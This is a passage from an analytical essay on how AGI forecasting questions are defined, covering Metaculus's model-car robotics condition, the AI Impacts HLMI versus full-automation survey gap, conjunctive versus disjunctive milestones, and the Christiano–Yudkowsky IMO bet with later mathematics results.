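In Barnett's version, judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans, and images and audio give them more ways to do so. A judge could ask for a photo of a hand holding up three fingers next to a kettle, then an hour later ask for one of the same kitchen from another angle. A system imitating a person would have to generate consistent images of an invented home.

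One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed, even though the condition begins with the word "reliably". A "sufficiently similar" test also counts. If a session ended ten minutes early or went ahead without audio, the administrators would have to decide whether it was similar enough.

### Building the car

The Ferrari 312 T4 raced in Formula One in 1979. The publisher De Agostini issued a 1:8 scale model of it, a little over half a metre long, with assembly guides. The question's criteria now link to a copy of De Agostini's guide page that the Internet Archive saved in January 2025.

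To build a kit like this, a robot has to read diagrams and pick the right part from many similar ones. It has to hold one piece steady while driving a small screw into another, and press parts together hard enough to fit without cracking them. Its gripper will often block the camera's view of the joint, so it also needs a sense of touch. It also has to notice mistakes before later parts cover them.

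Robots have become much better at household work. In one of the strongest results of 2026, a robot from the start-up Sunday folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate. It completed 778 folds across nine types of garment, according to company figures reported by Clark. Sunday says the same model is learning to fasten zips and prepare coffee.

This success rate would be poor for a long build. Suppose, for illustration, that the car takes 300 steps, that the robot gets each one right 99.1% of the time, and that it can't undo a mistake. It would then finish the car about 7% of the time:

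0.991³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07

The robot would need to get each step right almost 99.8% of the time to have an even chance of success. A real robot's chance could be much higher at the same per-step accuracy, because it could pick up a dropped screw and try again, though it couldn't repair a snapped part. Folding a shirt is also a different kind of step from fitting a tiny screw.

The criteria offset some of this difficulty because they require only one success. A developer whose robot finishes 7% of the time would have a roughly even chance of finishing at least one car in ten attempts, and could publish only the video of that one. The words "or the equivalent" also allow a different kit. However, the "unified" clause rules out a machine designed only for model cars, which a company could probably get to work sooner. The same system must build the car, hold the conversation, answer the MMLU questions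 and write the code.

### Language models in control of robots

Language models are the systems closest to meeting the other three conditions, so it matters how well they can control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The models controlled simulations of simple machines, a humanoid, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, as well as a physical version of the four-legged robot.

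The researchers varied how much help each model had. Under direct control, the model set every movement or motor force itself. It could also write a program to control the robot, or train a controller by trial and error. In the easiest set-up, it supervised a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that could already move that robot.

The arm experiments are the most relevant to the car. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, it received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors after every movement, then chose the next one. Nobody told it where the objects were. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of their attempts, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200. Newer models got further before failing, though, and were more likely to reach the right object and grasp it.

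Success rose sharply when a pretrained policy called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Mythos Preview overrode too many of its proposed movements, including good ones. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do by itself. On these, several language models improved on MolmoAct's results, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts, though each model had only 36.

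Two further experiments help explain what the models lack. In one, the researchers gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to find out what an object was and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%, which suggests that much of its trouble was judging where things were. In the other, the researchers kept only the first ten turns and the most recent ones from the record of what a model had done. Only one model did significantly worse, so the models evidently relied on their last few steps. That may be enough to move a plate but not to build a car, because a part fitted an hour ago can determine what goes on next.

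No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models computed their responses. Controlling the legged robots in real time would require about 83 decisions a second, but the models make one every few seconds.

But progress is fast. Clark describes a separate Anthropic project with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the project's tasks on its own, and people working with AI help needed 181 minutes to do them all. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did every task except moving a ball back to its starting position, in under ten minutes and without human help.

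The arm results all come from simulation, with one gripper and short tasks, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't set a limit on what the best current system could do. They do suggest that a language model would need a pretrained policy to build the car any time soon, and it is unclear whether that combination would satisfy the "unified" clause. A lenient panel might accept a language model paired with a general movement policy, because neither part is specialised for model cars, while a strict panel might insist on a single network. The question could therefore resolve years earlier under the lenient reading, even if the robots built equally good cars.

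### What the forecast measures if the car comes last

Barnett's question resolves only when a system meets every condition, so the last condition met sets the date. In February 2026, the median forecast was April 2033. If assembling the model car is the last condition met, that forecast is for when a system that already meets the others will first assemble a complicated kit. In that case, an AI that took over most office work in 2029 would bring the date forward only if it sped up robotics.

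Forecasters may not have the model-car requirement in mind. Metaculus displays "key factors" that users think could change the date, and Longterm Wiki's copy shows eight. They include a war over Taiwan, a collapse in AI funding, American regulation and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. None of the eight mentions robots. The list is weak evidence, because most of these events would slow robotics too, but anyone who expected the car requirement to be met last would presumably want to know about robot hands or training data for them.

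If many people are forecasting "general AI" as they understand the title, the median may be closer to what readers want to know, but it would be a worse prediction of when the question will resolve.

### Does general intelligence include physical skill?

Critics of the question say that robotics lags behind other abilities, so the requirement to assemble a model car could keep the question open long after AI can do remote jobs or help with scientific research. A system that automated all desk work but couldn't operate a robot would already be transformative. The creator of *In what year will we have AGI* dropped the robotics requirement for that market.

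Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on both MMLU and APPS, also left physical skill out of his definition of AGI. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)* quotes him and his colleagues explaining that they wanted to test what a mind can do, regardless of the quality of its actuators and sensors.

Defenders of the requirement reply that people use their intelligence to cook, repair things and look after children, so a machine that can't handle objects falls short of human generality. Barnett's condition also assumes "appropriate actuators", so a developer can choose any robot body. Anthropic's experiments give this side some support. Newer models got further with the same simulated arm, and a simple aid to locating objects raised one model's success rate fivefold. Some of robots' failures therefore come from their software, and those failures can't be excused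 by Hendrycks's distinction between mind and actuators.

Still, a physicist who can't build a model car because of paralysis is no less intelligent. The robotics requirement suits readers who want to know when machines will match people at everything, but it doesn't suit those who want advance warning of large changes in office work or research, because these could come years before the question resolves.

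Other critics think the question is too easy. None of its conditions requires a system to carry out a long project or come up with an original scientific idea. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* will resolve based on whether its creator is comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The market had only seven traders, who gave a 76% chance that the system would fall short. The two complaints are compatible, since a system could be unable to build the car and also unable to run a month-long project.

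### Barnett's longer Turing test

In July 2022 Barnett opened a question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. When a post cited an earlier operationalisation of his, he told its writer that the earlier version was out of date and described the new question as "a more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI". The new question leaves out the model car task and the MMLU and APPS benchmarks, but Barnett didn't say that including robotics had been a mistake.

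The test must last at least two consecutive hours. The judges and the humans competing against the AI must all have expert knowledge of current AI systems and how they fail. The judges try to identify the machine, while the human contestants try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human contestants.

This rule is much fairer to a good imitator than the Loebner contest's. Suppose an AI is indistinguishable from the five humans, so that each judge ranks all six at random. Each judge then has a one-in-six chance of putting the AI last. With four independent judges, the AI would fail only if at least three put it last. That would happen less than 2% of the time, whereas a perfect imitator would have missed the Loebner silver medal 31% of the time.

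The forecasts on Barnett's two questions roughly show how much harder people think the car makes the task. The median for the long Turing test was 10 May 2029 in October 2025, when Metaculus listed 175 forecasters. Two months earlier, the "general AI" question had a median of July 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before 28 November 2027. A straight line between those two points gives about a 33% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by May 2029.

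If the two Turing tests are equally hard and the two groups of forecasters agree, an AI that passes the conversation test by May 2029 has about a two-thirds chance (0.33 / 0.50) of having met the other conditions too, including the model car. That looks high, given that in 2026 the best language model under direct control completed 5.5% of its attempts at simple kitchen tasks. The two groups may disagree, since one is ten times the size of the other. But we would also expect this figure if many people forecasting "general AI" weren't giving the model car much thought.

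## Every task, every job or any one ability: the AI Impacts surveys

Anthony's and Barnett's questions each list four things that a machine must do. AI Impacts, a research group, instead asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. The group doesn't score the answers, so it can ask about the target directly rather than through a proxy. Even so, in 2023 two descriptions of what looks like the same target produced dates 69 years apart.

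AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to reply.

Each respondent answered a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions include instructions to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an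 advantage, such as jury service.

A job consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In all four surveys, however, researchers put FAOL much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, based on 774.

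| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The FAOL date given for the 2016 survey was recalculated later. The first paper on the surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put FAOL 122 years away, in 2138.

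AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2042 forecast was almost two years old when it was published. The group thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

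### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. So 2047 is not the middle respondent's answer, although people often call it a median.

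Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. Averaging the years directly would have been useless, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The median answers make more sense:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
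| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who had to name a year expected HLMI sooner than people who had to name a probability. The first group's median answer gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the second group's gave it a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio in the fitted curves, where the figures were 17 and 34 years. This difference doesn't explain why FAOL is expected later than HLMI, because both groups put FAOL later.

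The average curve for FAOL also hides a split among respondents. Adamczewski looked at the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average can therefore pass 50% in a year when few respondents put the probability near 50%.

### Why "every job" came so much later

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions.

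The order of the questions may be one reason the FAOL forecasts were later than the HLMI forecasts. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just given a distant date for one job can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents who got the HLMI question were not asked about individual occupations first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of conditions will all hold, and thinking about the hardest job first may have reduced this error among FAOL respondents.

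The survey also asked about 39 separate tasks, and the answers suggest that respondents didn't think of HLMI as the point when AI masters the last of many tasks. In 2023 they gave even odds that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, reach HLMI within 24, and solve a famous open problem within 27. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because humans rarely solve famous open problems and a machine could outperform human workers without solving one. But they leave only two years after publishable mathematics for AI to master every remaining task that HLMI requires.

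The changes between surveys are even harder to explain if respondents were adding up their forecasts for individual tasks. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. It seems more likely that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' general impression of AI than that the dates for harder tasks not on the list moved a lot.

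The word "occupation" may also bring to mind years of responsibility, difficult colleagues and physical work, while "task" suggests something short and self-contained. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggested that some people might include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated don't fit this explanation very well. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, we would expect more of them to have named electricians and plumbers.

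The preprint also suggested that some respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had replaced their workers. The name is easy to misread this way, and Sarma and colleagues did so in their report for RAND, where they wrote that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Their error is only weak evidence that respondents misread it too, because the respondents had the definition in front of them.

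Finally, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Anyone who expected a major war might therefore give a later date for FAOL, but respondents would have to think disruption very likely for this to explain the gap. When Adamczewski reproduced the original method, FAOL had a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If disruption were the only difference, the chance of it not delaying full automation beyond 2051 could be at most 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%, so respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance that it would.

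### What the random assignment can establish

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so optimists were as likely to get one as the other. The gap has also appeared in every survey, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. We can therefore be fairly confident that something about the questions caused it.

The random assignment doesn't show which difference affected the answers, because the wording, the warm-up questions and the assumption about disruption all changed together. To separate them, AI Impacts could give some people the FAOL question without the warm-up, give others the HLMI question after the warm-up, and tell everyone to make the same assumption about disruption. The comparison doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. It also doesn't show that any one researcher holds contradictory beliefs, because different people answered the two questions.

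Most readers hear only about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

His solution was to treat the two questions as versions of one question and combine the answers. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that people will quote a single headline number anyway, so it should at least use all the data. That is reasonable if respondents understood the two questions in the same way, but if they didn't, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. Quoting both dates seems better, because readers can see from the gap between them how little they should rely on either.

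### The latest date and the earliest date

HLMI and FAOL are both conjunctive milestones, which require every condition to be met, so each arrives only when its last condition is met. A disjunctive milestone needs only one of its conditions, so it arrives as soon as the first is met.

If the conditions are independent and condition *i* has probability *pᵢ* of holding by some year, then by that year:

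P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(at least one holds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a milestone has four independent conditions, each 90% likely to be met by 2035. The chance that all four are met is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a forecaster who is confident about every part should be much less confident about the whole. If the probabilities are instead 99%, 99%, 95% and 50%, the joint probability is about 47%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last condition. Raising the 95% to 100% would add about two points, while raising the 50% to 60% would add about nine. The forecast then depends mostly on when AI gains the slowest ability, whatever the question's title.

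A disjunctive milestone is reached when any one of its conditions is met. A forecaster who gives each of four independent conditions a 10% chance should therefore give the milestone a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

These figures change if the conditions are correlated. With perfect correlation, easier conditions hold whenever harder ones do, so the probability that they all hold equals that of the hardest condition. At the other extreme, no two conditions fail in the same future or, when any one condition is enough, no two hold in the same future.

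| Milestone | Greatest possible conflict | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, at 90% each | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| All four, at 99%, 99%, 95% and 50% | 43% | 47% | 50% |
| Any one of four, at 10% each | 40% | 34% | 10% |

AI abilities are probably positively correlated, because more computing power and better training methods improve many of them at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a general advance that makes all four conditions certain, and that without it each has an independent 50% chance. Each condition is still 90% likely overall, but the chance of all four is 81%, compared with 66% if they were independent. If there is instead an 80% chance of stagnation that rules out all four, and otherwise each has an independent 50% chance, then each condition is 10% likely overall. The chance of at least one is then 19%, compared with 34% if they were independent.

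Correlation barely affects the middle row of the table. When one ability is far behind the others, forecasters can ignore how the abilities are related and concentrate on the slowest one.

### Uneven abilities

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose each of four abilities is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, independently of the others. The median date for each is ten years away, but the median for the first to arrive is 3.2 years away, and for the last it is 16.8. Two people who agree about every ability could still give dates for "AGI" more than 13 years apart if one means the arrival of the first ability and the other means the last.

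If all four abilities arrived together, the two definitions would give the same date. The more uneven a system's abilities are, the further apart the dates will be. Unevenness matters less for people, because human mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a hard mathematics exam can nearly always hold a conversation and remember what happened yesterday, so an employer can infer a lot from one result. AI systems learn from whatever data and feedback developers have, and these vary by skill. Text is plentiful and a computer can check many mathematical answers, but recordings of skilled manual work are scarce.

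Progress can therefore widen the gap between disjunctive and conjunctive milestones. If developers make a model much better at what it already does well, it reaches disjunctive milestones sooner but conjunctive ones at about the same time. The gap narrows only when developers improve the model's weakest abilities.

Well before the current models, some researchers expected the last few tasks to take a long time to automate. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans do for pay. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would have an even chance of being able to do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. On this forecast, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

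### A score for ten abilities

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors tried to measure this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities, scored two OpenAI models out of ten on each, and added up each model's scores.

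| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the table doesn't describe today's best models. It does show how much the result depends on the way people combine the scores. If AGI requires full marks in every domain, neither model is close, since both scored zero in at least one. If full marks in any one domain were enough, GPT-5 would qualify, since it got them in two. The total falls between these extremes and is the only one of the three measures that shows how much better GPT-5 did overall.

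The total also hides GPT-5's zero for memory storage. The model could gain ten more points from better vision and speed without learning to store anything, and its score would rise to 67%. But a system that can't form lasting memories can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Developers can help by giving it notes and long documents to consult, though the paper describes such workarounds as covering up the missing ability. According to the paper, a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still be severely limited.

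A high threshold on a total score comes closer to setting a minimum for every domain. The Manifold market on this definition requires more than 95%. A system that qualifies has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must score more than five out of ten in every domain, though it could still be mediocre in one of them.

### Choosing between "all" and "any"

The main argument for conjunctive definitions is that narrow systems can't meet them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else, and any disjunctive milestone that listed chess would have been met that year. Both Metaculus questions require four different abilities for this reason.

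However, a definition that requires AI to do every task or every job is a poor warning of danger. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or FAOL, so neither date is much help in judging how near that danger is. The same applies to smaller harms. A system that could shut down power grids would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold a shirt, and an accountant could lose her job once machines can do accounting, whether or not they are any good at surgery.

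Supporters of conjunctive definitions can fairly reply that serious harm usually takes more than one ability. An attacker, for example, has to find a weakness, exploit it and avoid detection for long enough to do damage. But such harm doesn't require every human ability. Suppose there are six abilities, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving by some date, and three routes to a disaster, each requiring a separate pair of abilities. The chance that all six arrive is under 2%, and the chance that at least one arrives is over 98%. The chance that at least one route is open is 58%, so a forecast of either "all" or "any" would badly mislead someone who wanted to prevent the disaster.

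Disjunctive definitions also produce false alarms, and each item a question writer adds makes one more likely. If four independent conditions each have a 10% chance of holding, there is a 34% chance that at least one will hold. With ten such conditions, the chance rises to 65%. Conjunctive definitions have the opposite weakness, since ten independent conditions with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all holding.

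For most purposes it would be better to forecast each ability separately and let readers combine the dates to suit their decisions. AI Impacts already does some of this with its 39 task questions. It treats a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, though nobody can check the forecast date if no laboratory tries.

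## Olympiad mathematics as a sign of mathematical research ability

Mathematics was one of the abilities that forecasters predicted separately, usually by asking when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students held every July. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

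The contest suits question writers because it has a known date, the problems are new each year, experienced markers grade the proofs, and the medal thresholds allow a direct comparison with people. A lucky guess earns few points without a proof. Some forecasters also thought that an AI winning the medal would reveal something about reasoning in general. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that people were still better than GPT-4 at reasoning. It suggests that nothing else fundamental would be left once AI could beat humans at mathematics.

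Most readers want to know when AI will be able to do mathematical research, and an Olympiad medal was a proxy for that. Few care about success in a high-school contest for its own sake.

### A bet about sudden progress

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about how AI would improve. Christiano expected fairly steady progress through many modest advances, while Yudkowsky thought a new method could produce a sudden jump. In one discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger asked why the rarity of high-impact innovations should matter here, since an algorithm that does science at human level without huge computing power either exists or doesn't.

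Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double within four years before the world ends, but he could collect on that bet only when the end was visibly near. They settled on the IMO, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem, usually number 6. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. So both Christiano and Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably not win gold by 2025.

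Christiano also wrote down how he would change his forecasts if AI won gold, as Tetlock had wanted debaters to do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to far greater abilities, from 30% to 50%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 2.3, so he regarded the medal as decent but far from decisive evidence.

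He also expected to learn little from the bet overall. If an event with an 8% chance would raise his probability from 25% to 40%, then the event not happening could lower it only to about 24%. By McCaslin and colleagues' value-of-information measure, the bet would remove less than 1% of his uncertainty about transformative AI by 2040.

Christiano said that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment, because theorem proving had attracted so little. He proposed that Yudkowsky get one "bit" of credit if AI won gold, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. When a commenter called this far too strong, Christiano moved the proposal to a footnote and agreed that neither man had thought about the question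 very carefully. After the bet ended, another commenter admitted to having lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

### What the 2022 tournament expected

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. One question was what year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

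The organisers later scored the 38 questions that had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard AI tests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
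|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (contest problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast the medal better than the superforecasters did, but how much better depends on the scoring rule. The experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95, both of which are poor. A logarithmic rule separates the two groups more clearly because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

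Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. This is a reason to be cautious about giving Yudkowsky much credit on larger matters for one good forecast about a contest.

### Gold in July 2025

DeepMind had come close in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, but took up to three days on some of them. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao still said that IMO problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, one of his reasons was that developers couldn't hire enough people to grade long proofs during training.

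The next month OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42. It worked under contest time limits, without internet access or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind reported the same score for its system, graded by the contest's own coordinators. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Scientific American noted that 35 was the minimum for gold and that 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

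One mark fewer would have meant silver, which Christiano had said in advance wouldn't change his mind at all. He had also said that gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a full success, but by less. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and it didn't solve it.

In 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post who had sat on the jury of a harder contest described almost this outcome. The commenter pointed out that a specialised program might get 35 points on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6. But the commenter was thinking of a collection of solvers for geometry and particular kinds of equation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI said its model was general-purpose, with "very little IMO-specific work", and that it had used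 the same training system for its entry in a programming contest. If so, the medal was better evidence of research ability than the forecasters of 2021 had reason to expect, because a general method is more likely than a geometry solver to work on other mathematics.

Two companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 contest. A perfect score requires solving problem 6, so if independent markers confirm the claims, the main qualification on the 2025 results no longer applies.

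The wording of the questions still mattered after the event. The Decoder reported that prediction markets had put the odds under 20% before the announcement, for slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI had met. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes a copy of the Manifold market on the bet, saved in July 2025, that shows it at 45%. Traders in that market had to work out whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year, since Yudkowsky and Christiano had each used the looser phrase at some point. The market resolved as yes once Christiano agreed.

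Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open two months after the announcements because neither winning system was open source. The median forecast at that point was August 2026. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that a condition like this was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" to recognising that the ability existed.

### How contest problems differ from research

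An olympiad contestant knows that every problem has a solution that fits on a few pages and needs only school mathematics, though perhaps used very cleverly. This is a large hint, because the contestant has reason to keep looking and to distrust any approach that becomes long. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, whether anyone can prove it with existing methods, or whether it is worth another month of work.

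The time limit allows 90 minutes per problem on average, so the contest can't test whether someone can keep a line of thought going for a year. It also doesn't test knowledge of the literature. Research usually starts from other people's theorems, and a researcher has to know which of them apply and whether somebody has already answered the question.

Developers have plenty of contest problems to train on. Decades of past papers come with official solutions, and national competitions add many more. Developers can also grade a new attempt against a known answer. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts contest problems with research problems, which require complete arguments in specialised fields, where outsiders can hardly tell whether a proof is correct.

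Some olympiad problems are also easier for machines than for teenagers. Christiano and his commenters discussed geometry problems and inequalities in three variables that a program can solve by heavy calculation. The selection committee has no reason to reject these, because a student couldn't do the calculation in time. The bet also covered four contests, any of which could have had a set of problems that favoured AI.

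All this suggests that AI could win gold long before it could do research. A sceptic in 2025 could reasonably have predicted a gap of many years.

### What followed the medal

| Date | Result | Months after the medal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 6.3% | 0 |
| October 2025 | Best score on Tier 4 is 13%; OpenAI staff withdraw a claim about Erdős problems | 3 |
| February 2026 | Mixed results on ten research problems in First Proof | 7 |
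| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit-distance conjecture | 10 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes ten results on long-standing problems | 13 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores about 98% on Tier 4 but solves 2 of 68 open Erdős problems; OpenAI publishes a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations | 14 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts | 15 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. The hardest ones, in Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that October, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the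 model scored 98%, and Epoch's figure is 97.6%.

Epoch changed the test during this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Errors can lower scores, so the corrections could explain part of the rise, but only a small part. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 6.3% would have meant solving only about 11% of the rest.

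OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which may have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides some reassurance. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

Tier 4 is closer to research than the olympiad is, but each problem still has an answer that its author knows and a computer can check. A model can sometimes find that answer without the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions two problems by Jay Pantone that models solved validly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem's author thought models were failing because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. A model that does this can still get the right answer if the assumption is true, but an unproved assumption could ruin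 a research paper.

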